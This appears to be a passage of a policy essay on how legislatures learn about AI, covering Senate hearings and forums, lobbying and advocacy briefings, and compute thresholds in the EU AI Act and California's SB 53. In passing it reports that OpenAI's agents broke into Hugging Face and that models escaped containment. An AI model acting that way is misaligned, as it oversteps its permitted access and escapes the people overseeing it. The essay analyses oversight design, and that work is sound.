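Much of the hearing was friendly. Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. When Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, Altman was enthusiastic but Montgomery opposed it. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute saw the warm reception as a sign that private events, including a dinner Altman held for lawmakers, had worked well (AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*). She also objected to the claim that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp, because that claim shifts responsibility to the industry.

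A public transcript lets anyone go back and compare the witnesses' statements with later events.

| Statement in May 2023 | Later events |
|---|---|
| Altman: OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model" | OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 |
| Altman: OpenAI would welcome a licensing agency | In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous |
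| Altman: GPT-4 and similar systems are good at "tasks, not jobs" | By November 2026, public models completed half of some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours |
| Marcus: artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away | Nobody can score this yet, but 2073 now looks far too late |

The statements are hard to score fairly. Altman may have meant only that OpenAI had no advertising at the time, and Marcus offered his figure of 50 years as a rough guess. If the subcommittee had asked for written claims with dates, it would be easier to tell who was wrong.

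### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were unsuited to AI. He wanted leading experts to talk to one another while senators "just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. He and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests.

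The first forum drew more than 65 of the 100 senators, and its 22 guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recorded who attended each session. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth, on catastrophic risks, and five attended the ninth, on national security. Congressional staff also attended the eighth, so some of the information reached the people who draft bills. But most of the senators who heard the executives at the first forum did not hear the experts on catastrophic risk.

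The press and the public were shut out. Elizabeth Warren complained that senators at the first forum sat and asked no questions (Axios (2023)). Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the lack of researchers and academics on the guest list, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. Josh Hawley dismissed the guests from outside the industry as being there to make the event look better. Two of the hosts responded to critics in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*. Todd Young challenged them to say who was missing, and Mike Rounds pointed out that the guests competed and disagreed with one another.

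The guest numbers partly support the hosts. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. But at the first forum, the one most senators attended, about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from big technology companies. The ninth was also lopsided, with only two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests. Schumer directed his first few questions there to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who stressed the need for more government funding.

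The fourth forum also had only two hours for 16 guests, or seven and a half minutes each. According to several people in the room, the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke for a notable share of that time, while Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, didn't get a chance to speak again about bias in bank lending. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned that some AI products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, seem not to work for anyone. He suggested requiring sellers to disclose how well such products work, which would help buyers as much as lawmakers.

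At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their probabilities of doom and of hope from artificial general intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed that the people who put doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Asking everyone in turn exposed a pattern that separate speeches might have hidden. But a probability of "doom" with no definition or date can't be checked, and no public record shows who gave which number. Guests' written statements are public, including one by Omaar (2023), a policy analyst who attended. Outsiders can read what guests planned to say, but not how they answered when someone disagreed.

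The hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. According to the roadmap, the forums followed three briefings for senators, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate devoted to AI. The roadmap leaves most legislation to the Senate's committees. Its most prominent request is for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. That figure comes from the final report of a national commission chaired by Schmidt, which finished its work in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and before the forums.

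The senators may still have learned a great deal. Cynthia Lummis said she had expected the first forum to be "a nothingburger" but found it extremely helpful. Schumer reported that every guest there raised a hand when he asked whether government should regulate AI, but people can agree on that while holding very different beliefs about what AI can do.

### Private briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, described its meetings with British lawmakers in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). It reports that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional chatbot use. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian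 believed that a company's board would stop its AI if it posed unacceptable risks, which assumes that the board would find out about those risks.

García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. Its advice to avoid jargon, tell every party the same thing and suggest a next step for the lawmaker is mostly sensible. Staff and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did.

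A lawmaker's signature is better evidence of willingness to take a public position than of understanding the issue, though ControlAI treats it as a sign of understanding. Support grew faster after the first 40 or 50 signatures because supporters introduced their colleagues, and some later signatories may have trusted those colleagues more than the argument. García Martínez also recommends showing lawmakers the names of the Nobel laureates and chief executives who have warned of extinction. The names get lawmakers' attention, and expert opinion is real evidence, but lawmakers don't learn from a list of names why these people are worried.

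Private briefings can also influence who speaks in public. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the group's work for a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and several others who share its concerns. A lawmaker who heard the same argument in a private meeting and then at a hearing might have mistaken the testimony for independent confirmation.

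Companies have far more people to do the same kind of work. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count quoted by García Martínez, though many would have worked on other subjects, such as tax or privacy. British lawmakers told ControlAI that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits.

Two members of the US House became more sceptical of frontier risks around 2024. Ted Lieu, who had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, told POLITICO a year later that he would need to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). The timing doesn't prove that lobbying changed anyone's mind. Lieu's request was also reasonable,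 and advocates should have been able to answer it. From April 2026 they could point to Claude Mythos for a specific answer, at least on hacking, so someone with reasonable doubts in 2024 would have needed to reconsider them.

### Congress in 2026

On 3 March 2026, five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Its industry witnesses described AI as a way to save lives and fill labour shortages, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. They may have been right, since the same generation of AI can include systems that help nurses and systems that break into networks. But a senator who attended only this hearing that spring would have been badly prepared for the Mythos announcement in April.

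Nine days after the Mythos announcement, members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable where each described their worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, mentions federal workers who might put sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, and military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to let troops use lethal force. A session like this is an easy way to find out what lawmakers believe, and staff could turn each worry into a question for an expert.

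After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 written questions with a deadline of 1 October, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A company can't use up the time with a long answer to the first written question, as it can in a hearing. If Hawley publishes the replies, anyone can see which questions the company avoided.

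### Advisers who stay

Someone has to keep track of AI between hearings, briefings and forums. The Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972 to study new technologies, could have done this. Committees could request reports from it, and its staff helped them judge competing experts. A new Republican majority in the House led the move to abolish it in 1995.

Ban and colleagues found that committees that lost their in-house experts also invited fewer from outside. They compared the two House committees that had relied most on the office with the other committees, before and after it closed. In those two committees, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks, which had been 7.3%, fell by at least 24% relative to the others. A likely reason is that the office's staff had known whom to invite. Congress also cut committee staff that year, but it did so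 for all committees, so the cuts don't easily explain why these two lost more. The size of the effect is uncertain because the affected group included only two committees.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken on some of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment, and in 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team. Besides explaining AI, it can investigate how agencies use it, which the former office was not designed to do. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings that outside experts review before publication, and it brings in doctoral students as fellows. Its four-page briefings suit MPs with few staff, but they can go out of date within months.

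The EU's scientific panel for AI advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which enforce the AI Act. Its independent experts can also formally alert the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament need their own source of advice, because they may want to know whether those bodies are enforcing the law properly.

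These bodies work slowly, mainly because they check what they publish. A legislature could ask its science office for a two-page update every quarter, listing only what AI can do that it couldn't do three months earlier, and keep the longer reports on their usual schedule.

### Do lawmakers end up with more accurate beliefs?

Most of the figures in this field measure activity or support, such as the number of guests at a forum or signatures collected by ControlAI, rather than how well lawmakers understand AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the group's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and that 11 MPs, including some of its signatories, co-sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk. These results suggest that the campaign persuades people, but an equally skilled company lobbying the same MPs might persuade them of the opposite.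 Ban and colleagues' data show whom Congress listened to, but not what its members believed afterwards.

The experiments on officials described earlier measured beliefs directly, and legislatures could do the same by turning the eight-task question suggested earlier for directors into a short quiz. Suppose the best AI can do five of the tasks and can't do the other three. Before a session, a lawmaker thinks AI can do three of the five and one of the other three, which makes five correct answers:

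3 + 2 = 5

After an alarming session, the lawmaker thinks AI can do all eight:

5 + 0 = 5

The lawmaker is much more impressed by AI but no better informed about it. Even so, the lawmaker's score would have risen from three correct answers to five on a quiz that listed only things AI can do.

A group like ControlAI could also test whether its briefings cause any improvement. It could randomly assign 70 lawmakers to be briefed in spring and another 70 in autumn, then give all of them the quiz in summer. If scores typically vary by about 1.5 points between people, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.7 points. Busy lawmakers may refuse to take a test, especially one that could embarrass them, so the answers should be anonymous. Their staff may be more willing, and often know more about what the lawmaker will read.

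### How to run a useful session

The procedure below is for a committee with two hours and a few weeks to prepare. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Ask for written claims.** Two weeks ahead, each expert sends up to three claims about what AI can or can't do, with a date, a probability and a result that would prove each one wrong. "By June 2027, a novice with a model on sale will be able to get into a mock hospital network: 60%" is specific enough. Experts also declare who pays them.
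2. **Invite people who disagree about AI.** Four speakers get half an hour each, including questions, compared with seven and a half minutes at the fourth forum. The majority and the minority can choose two each, but staff should check that they disagree about what AI can do, since people who differ only over regulation may share the same mistake. The speakers read one another's claims beforehand and spend their time on the differences.
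3. **Run a live test.** Members pick a task from their own work, as Klobuchar did. Someone who doesn't work for the developer runs a current model ten times, and the committee sees all ten results. For a dangerous ability, a government testing institute can present results from a mock-up in a closed session.
4. **Measure what people learned.** Members and staff take the anonymous quiz before and after.
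5. **Keep a dated record and return to it.** The committee publishes the claims, the test setup and the results, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Six months later it calls the same experts back to go through their claims, and repeats the test with the newest model.

Companies may be reluctant to make forecasts that could embarrass them later. The committee can't force anyone to give a useful forecast, but it can publish that a company declined. If nearly all specialists agree on a point, inviting one expert from each side makes the question look more open than it is, so the chair should ask each speaker how many colleagues share their view and have the science office check the answers.

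Attendance will probably be poor, judging by the later forums, because members have votes and other meetings. The committee should therefore plan the session for their staff as well and give each absent member a one-page list of the claims and test results. The follow-up is the easiest part to drop because press coverage will have faded by then, so it is safer to set its date before the first session starts.

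## Monitoring the capability assumptions written into AI rules

A committee can call its experts back after six months to review their forecasts, but usually nobody is responsible for reviewing the forecasts that laws depend on. For example, a rule that covers only the AI models trained with the most computing makes sense only if other models are fairly harmless. That premise is a *capability assumption*, a belief about what AI can do on which a rule, threshold or plan depends, and it can stop being true without anyone breaking the rule.

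### From army planning to warning signs

Leveson set out a method for monitoring assumptions in the 2015 paper on leading safety indicators. The method adapts a technique that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed that planners start from what their present plans take for granted, because they can know this. They thought the usual approach, extrapolating current trends to a single most likely future, was too risky in very uncertain times. Under their method, planners list the important assumptions, work out which ones could fail within the planning period, and decide what to watch for and what to do. RAND's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

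Leveson's version is for engineers and managers who have judged a system to be safe. Their judgement depends on assumptions about the equipment, staff and surroundings that can become false over the years. At Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which released a deadly gas in 1984, the operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep a dangerous chemical cool. Someone turned the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it no longer warned staff when the chemical rose above its original limit.

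The table defines the method's five main terms. Its examples involve an invented agency whose safety rules cover only AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator | A warning sign that an assumption has failed or is getting weaker | A model below the line does almost as well as the best models on a hacking test |
| Shaping action | Something done to keep an assumption true | Requiring developers to block customers who copy their models' abilities on a large scale |
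| Hedging action | Something done now in case the assumption fails | Drafting a lower threshold before anyone needs it |
| Signpost | An observable change, chosen in advance, that triggers a planned review or response | The first model below the line to pass the hacking test |
| Assumption checking | Asking regularly whether an assumption still holds, even if no signpost has appeared | Testing the strongest models below the line every quarter |

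Signposts help detect changes that someone foresaw, and assumption checking is meant to catch the rest. Dewar and colleagues also allow shaping actions that make an assumption fail, if its failure would be welcome. For example, an agency that assumes it can't test unreleased models might try to make such testing possible.

For each indicator, Leveson wants a record, written in advance, of the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. Someone outside the project may have to do the checking, because the project's managers are under pressure to keep it going.

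### Why ask whether an assumption could fail?

Many safety analysts multiply the harm from an event by its probability, and they may drop a hazard early if the probability looks tiny. Leveson objects that for new technology the probability is often little more than a guess. Boeing assumed that the lithium-ion batteries of its 787 aircraft would fail once in 10 million flight hours. They failed twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

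Leveson therefore asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the life of the system. A meteorite could hit an aircraft, but none ever has and nothing has made a strike more likely, so engineers can ignore the possibility. Almost anything more plausible goes on the list. Leveson accepts that plausibility is a rough stand-in for likelihood, but people are less likely to badly misjudge a yes-or-no question than a figure such as one in 10 million.

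The approach suits compute thresholds well. When legislators chose them, nobody had a record of how often models below the threshold had turned out to be dangerous, so any probability would have been invented. Legislators could much more easily foresee that such a model could appear while the law was in force, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

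### Evidence for the method

Collecting many accurate measurements doesn't help if none of them tests the assumption that is about to fail. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on its space shuttle programme just before it lost *Columbia* in 2003. According to Leveson, none of them helped to predict the loss or showed that the programme was becoming more dangerous. Managers had come to treat the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank as a maintenance problem, and a piece of it fatally damaged the wing.

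A trial at a drinking water plant gives the method some support. Researchers used a procedure based on STAMP to look for warning signs and found 43, six of which the plant was already using. Management and staff thought 14 of the 43 were important enough to include in the plant's safety system, so at least eight of the 14 were new to the plant.

This shows that a structured search can find signs that experienced staff had missed and consider worth having. The evidence comes from only one plant, and whether that plant became safer is unknown. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. The case for monitoring assumptions depends mostly on how little work it takes. An early version of Leveson's analysis listed 250 risks in NASA's reformed safety organisation, and most didn't need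 continual assessment.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that this figure was still in place in July 2026, two years after the law was passed. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, used 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same figure but applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have copied California's threshold.

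The European and American thresholds differ tenfold, which suggests that neither marks a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the definitions have no strong technical basis. No model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when the White House chose that figure, and the first to pass it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. The article cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A testing office that could examine 30 models properly would struggle with 200, most of which would be far from the frontier by then.

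### How DeepSeek-V3 stayed under the line

The political reaction to DeepSeek-R1 was mostly about money and China, but R1 also tested the EU's assumption about compute. DeepSeek published enough for anyone to estimate the training compute of V3, the model R1 was built on.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text (a word or part of one), each parameter in use takes about six arithmetic operations, two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustment. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

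6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. An official who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that V3 was at six times the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek's chip records provide a check on this estimate. V3 used 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 10 billion seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is believable for a large training run, so the published figures are consistent with one another.

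Judging by its cost, the extra training that produced R1 added only about 5% to the chip time. R1 was therefore also far below the compute threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, although it matched OpenAI's o1 on contest mathematics. Being good at mathematics doesn't make a model a systemic risk, but R1 arguably met the law's definition of high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and R1 came close to the best on sale.

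At V3's cost per operation, a training run that reached the EU's threshold would cost about $17 million, and one that reached California's about $170 million. The same money buys a more capable model every year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, the computing needed to train a given model would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half years. If costs fell fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei estimates, and the whole saving came from needing less computing, this would take 20 months.

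### Distillation and thinking time

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability, because a small model can learn from a large model's outputs without repeating the large model's training. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens of text, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and a "student" with 30 billion parameters trains on that text. The student's total training compute depends on which of these steps count under the law.

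| What counts towards the student's total | FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Its training and the writing of the text | 9.8 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

California's definition includes later changes that a developer makes to an existing model. On a plain reading, it excludes the teacher if the student is a new model, so the first row would apply. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that part in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording. The EU's recital counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which suggests that the second row applies.

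The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that test, the total for a distilled model has to include the computing that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Applying the same principle to systemic risk would put the student in the third row. But a company that distils a competitor's model without permission probably doesn't know how much computing the original took, and doesn't want to report it.

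Reasoning models cause a different problem because they do much of their computing when they answer. V3 uses about 3.7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first works through the problem for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve something it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same. A model can therefore be below the threshold when officials classify it and become more capable later, when a customer pays for longer thinking or runs many copies at once.

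### A first filter

Recital 111 calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. Defenders of compute thresholds can accept everything above and still want to keep compute as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions, including whether developers can tell early on that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Compute does better on both than most measures of capability.

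This is a good defence against the complaint that the filter catches harmless models. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold can submit evidence that it poses no systemic risk. The defence is weaker when the filter misses dangerous models, because nobody examines them further unless the rules provide another way to include them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 has no similar provision, so a dangerous model that its filter misses gets no further examination under that law.

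### Ways to correct a rule

The table compares ways to correct a threshold that no longer fits. The times exclude the months that officials may need to notice the problem and prepare a response.

| Means | Who can start it | How long it takes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating one model (EU) | The Commission | No fixed waiting period | The duties for that model |
| Alert from the scientific panel (EU) | A majority of the panel | As long as the members need to agree | Nothing until the Commission acts |
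| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission | Usually three to six months after adoption | The threshold for everyone |
| Annual review (California) | The Department of Technology, by a fixed date | Up to a year, and then a new law | Nothing until the legislature acts |
| Expiry date | Nobody needs to | Until the date in the law | The rule lapses unless someone renews it |
| Ordinary amendment | Whoever can propose laws | About eight months for the EU's 2026 changes | Anything |

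Designation is the quickest way to deal with a single surprise. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet them. The Commission can also designate such a model if it learns about it another way. The developer can't ask for a reassessment until six months after designation. Each designation settles only one case, so if ten companies release models like R1 in a year, the Commission has to make ten decisions.

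A *delegated act* lets the Commission change a detail of a law without passing a new one. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission first consults experts chosen by the member states. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. They can also let the act take effect early or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Under the law, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with technology, but the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary.

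Members of the scientific panel can issue an alert without waiting for the Commission to notice a problem. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* says the panel has 60 members, and SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* says an alert needs a simple majority, so 31 experts must agree. This protects companies from one member's hunch but could delay an urgent warning. The panel's members were appointed in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel has since contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment.

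California's review is slower. The department must send the state legislature its recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though it can still consider later evidence. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. In that time, time horizons would grow about 39-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

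Ordinary legislation can pass quickly when politicians have a deadline. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July, just before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The package did not change the compute threshold.

An expiry date takes effect even if nobody is paying attention, but it can remove a protection just as AI becomes more dangerous. It would be safer to let only the threshold expire and keep the duty in place. A law could, for instance, halve the threshold every 16 months unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it. Companies would then have a reason to send the regulator the evidence it needs about whether smaller models are harmless. But halving the threshold would bring in even more models, so the regulator would also need a quick way to exempt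 harmless ones.

### A register of four assumptions

A belief record lists what an overseer thinks, while a register of assumptions also lists who will check each belief and what will happen if it is wrong. El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) designed a similar format for British road safety in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*. They distinguish assumptions that people can observe directly from those that need an audit or other indirect check.

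The register below is for the invented agency, which has set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

| Assumption | Indicator | Next check | Owner | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models below the line don't help novices break into hospital networks | More than 3 of 20 novices get into a mock network with the strongest such model | 1 March 2027, then every quarter | The national testing institute | Repeat the test within two weeks; if the result holds, designate the model and propose a lower threshold |
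| Developers report their training compute correctly | The agency's estimate is more than twice the reported figure | Within a month of each report | An audit team that has no other dealings with developers | Demand chip records and treat the model as covered until they arrive |
| Longer thinking doesn't make a harmless model dangerous | The model completes at least two more of ten mock intrusions with 100 times the thinking time | 1 June 2027, then every six months | The national testing institute | Test such models at the longest thinking time that customers can buy, and designate any that fail |
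| The agency can change the threshold before AI outgrows it | The last change took longer than two doublings of METR's time horizons | 1 September 2027, then every year | The legislature's auditor | Ask the legislature for power to make temporary changes |

The fourth assumption, which is the easiest to forget, is about the agency itself. At METR's latest estimate, two doublings take about seven months. A European delegated act could take six months after its adoption to take effect, so it would fail this check if the Commission spent more than about five weeks drafting it and consulting experts. The agency can see before September that it may have the same problem.

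Some precautions are worth taking straight away. The agency can draft the lower threshold and agree a contract with the testing institute for urgent work. If the assumptions hold, it will have wasted a few weeks of staff time.

### False alarms

Suppose one novice in ten could get into the mock network without AI. Even if the strongest model below the threshold added nothing, there would be a 13% chance that more than three of the 20 novices succeeded. Over four quarterly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 43%. An agency that announced a new threshold after every alarm would soon lose the trust of companies and legislators.

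Repeating the test with 20 new novices before acting reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 7% a year, but it also makes real dangers easier to miss. If a model raised the novices' success rate to 30%, a single test would set off the alarm 89% of the time, but both tests would do so only 80% of the time. For a danger as serious as an attack on hospitals, the agency could take cheap and reversible steps after the first alarm, such as warning the hospitals, and take legal steps only after the second.

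More indicators produce more false alarms. El Badaoui and colleagues point out that the procedure used at the water plant produced so many warning signs that they became hard to manage. If each of NASA's 600 monthly metrics had given a false alarm only 1% of the time, managers would have had about six to investigate every month. A register with four lines will miss some things, but its owners can take each alarm seriously.

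### Indicators supplied by the company

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must not be "the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead". They were writing for an army, which expects its enemies to deceive it. A regulator's relations with developers are friendlier, but a company that can avoid expensive duties by reporting 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25 has a reason to undercount. It could also honestly plan its training to stop just below the threshold. A cluster of reports just below the threshold would be a warning sign, and a regulator could easily check for one.

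The calculation for V3 was possible only because DeepSeek published the model's parameter and token counts. Most leading American developers keep these numbers secret, so outsiders must estimate them, often with wide margins of error. The agency's audit team would need the power to see chip records, which are harder to fake than a single total because they have to match electricity bills and cloud invoices.

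The Commission gained powers of this kind on 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that it can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena argues that what counts as "frontier" or "safe" still depends partly on developers' own criteria, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public list of these choices, which would let officials compare companies without telling them what to choose. The list might also help officials notice a change like the one at Bhopal. If a developer raised the score that counts as dangerous just after its new model had exceeded the old limit, the change would be on record.

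### Reviews without power to act

Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found that many of the plant's safety devices were inoperable or inadequate. The audit report identified most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but Union Carbide never made sure that anyone corrected them.

Several AI reviews can identify problems without requiring anyone to act on them. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. The EU's scientific panel can issue an alert, after which the Commission "may" use its powers, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The Commission does have a duty to update the threshold, but no deadline for doing so.

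*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while nobody knows which rules would work. Companies disclose how they manage risks, government bodies check their claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws. This reasonably answers the fear of regulating too early, but it works only if legislators act on the evidence while it is still current.

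*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November to strengthen California's powers over AI. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

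Legislators could give a review some force by letting its recommendation take effect automatically unless they reject it within, say, 90 days. The main objection is that unelected officials would then decide whom the law covers. But the EU's delegated acts already work on this principle, and elected bodies can still object to them. Legislators who find that too much could let a recommended threshold apply for six months and then lapse unless they confirm it.
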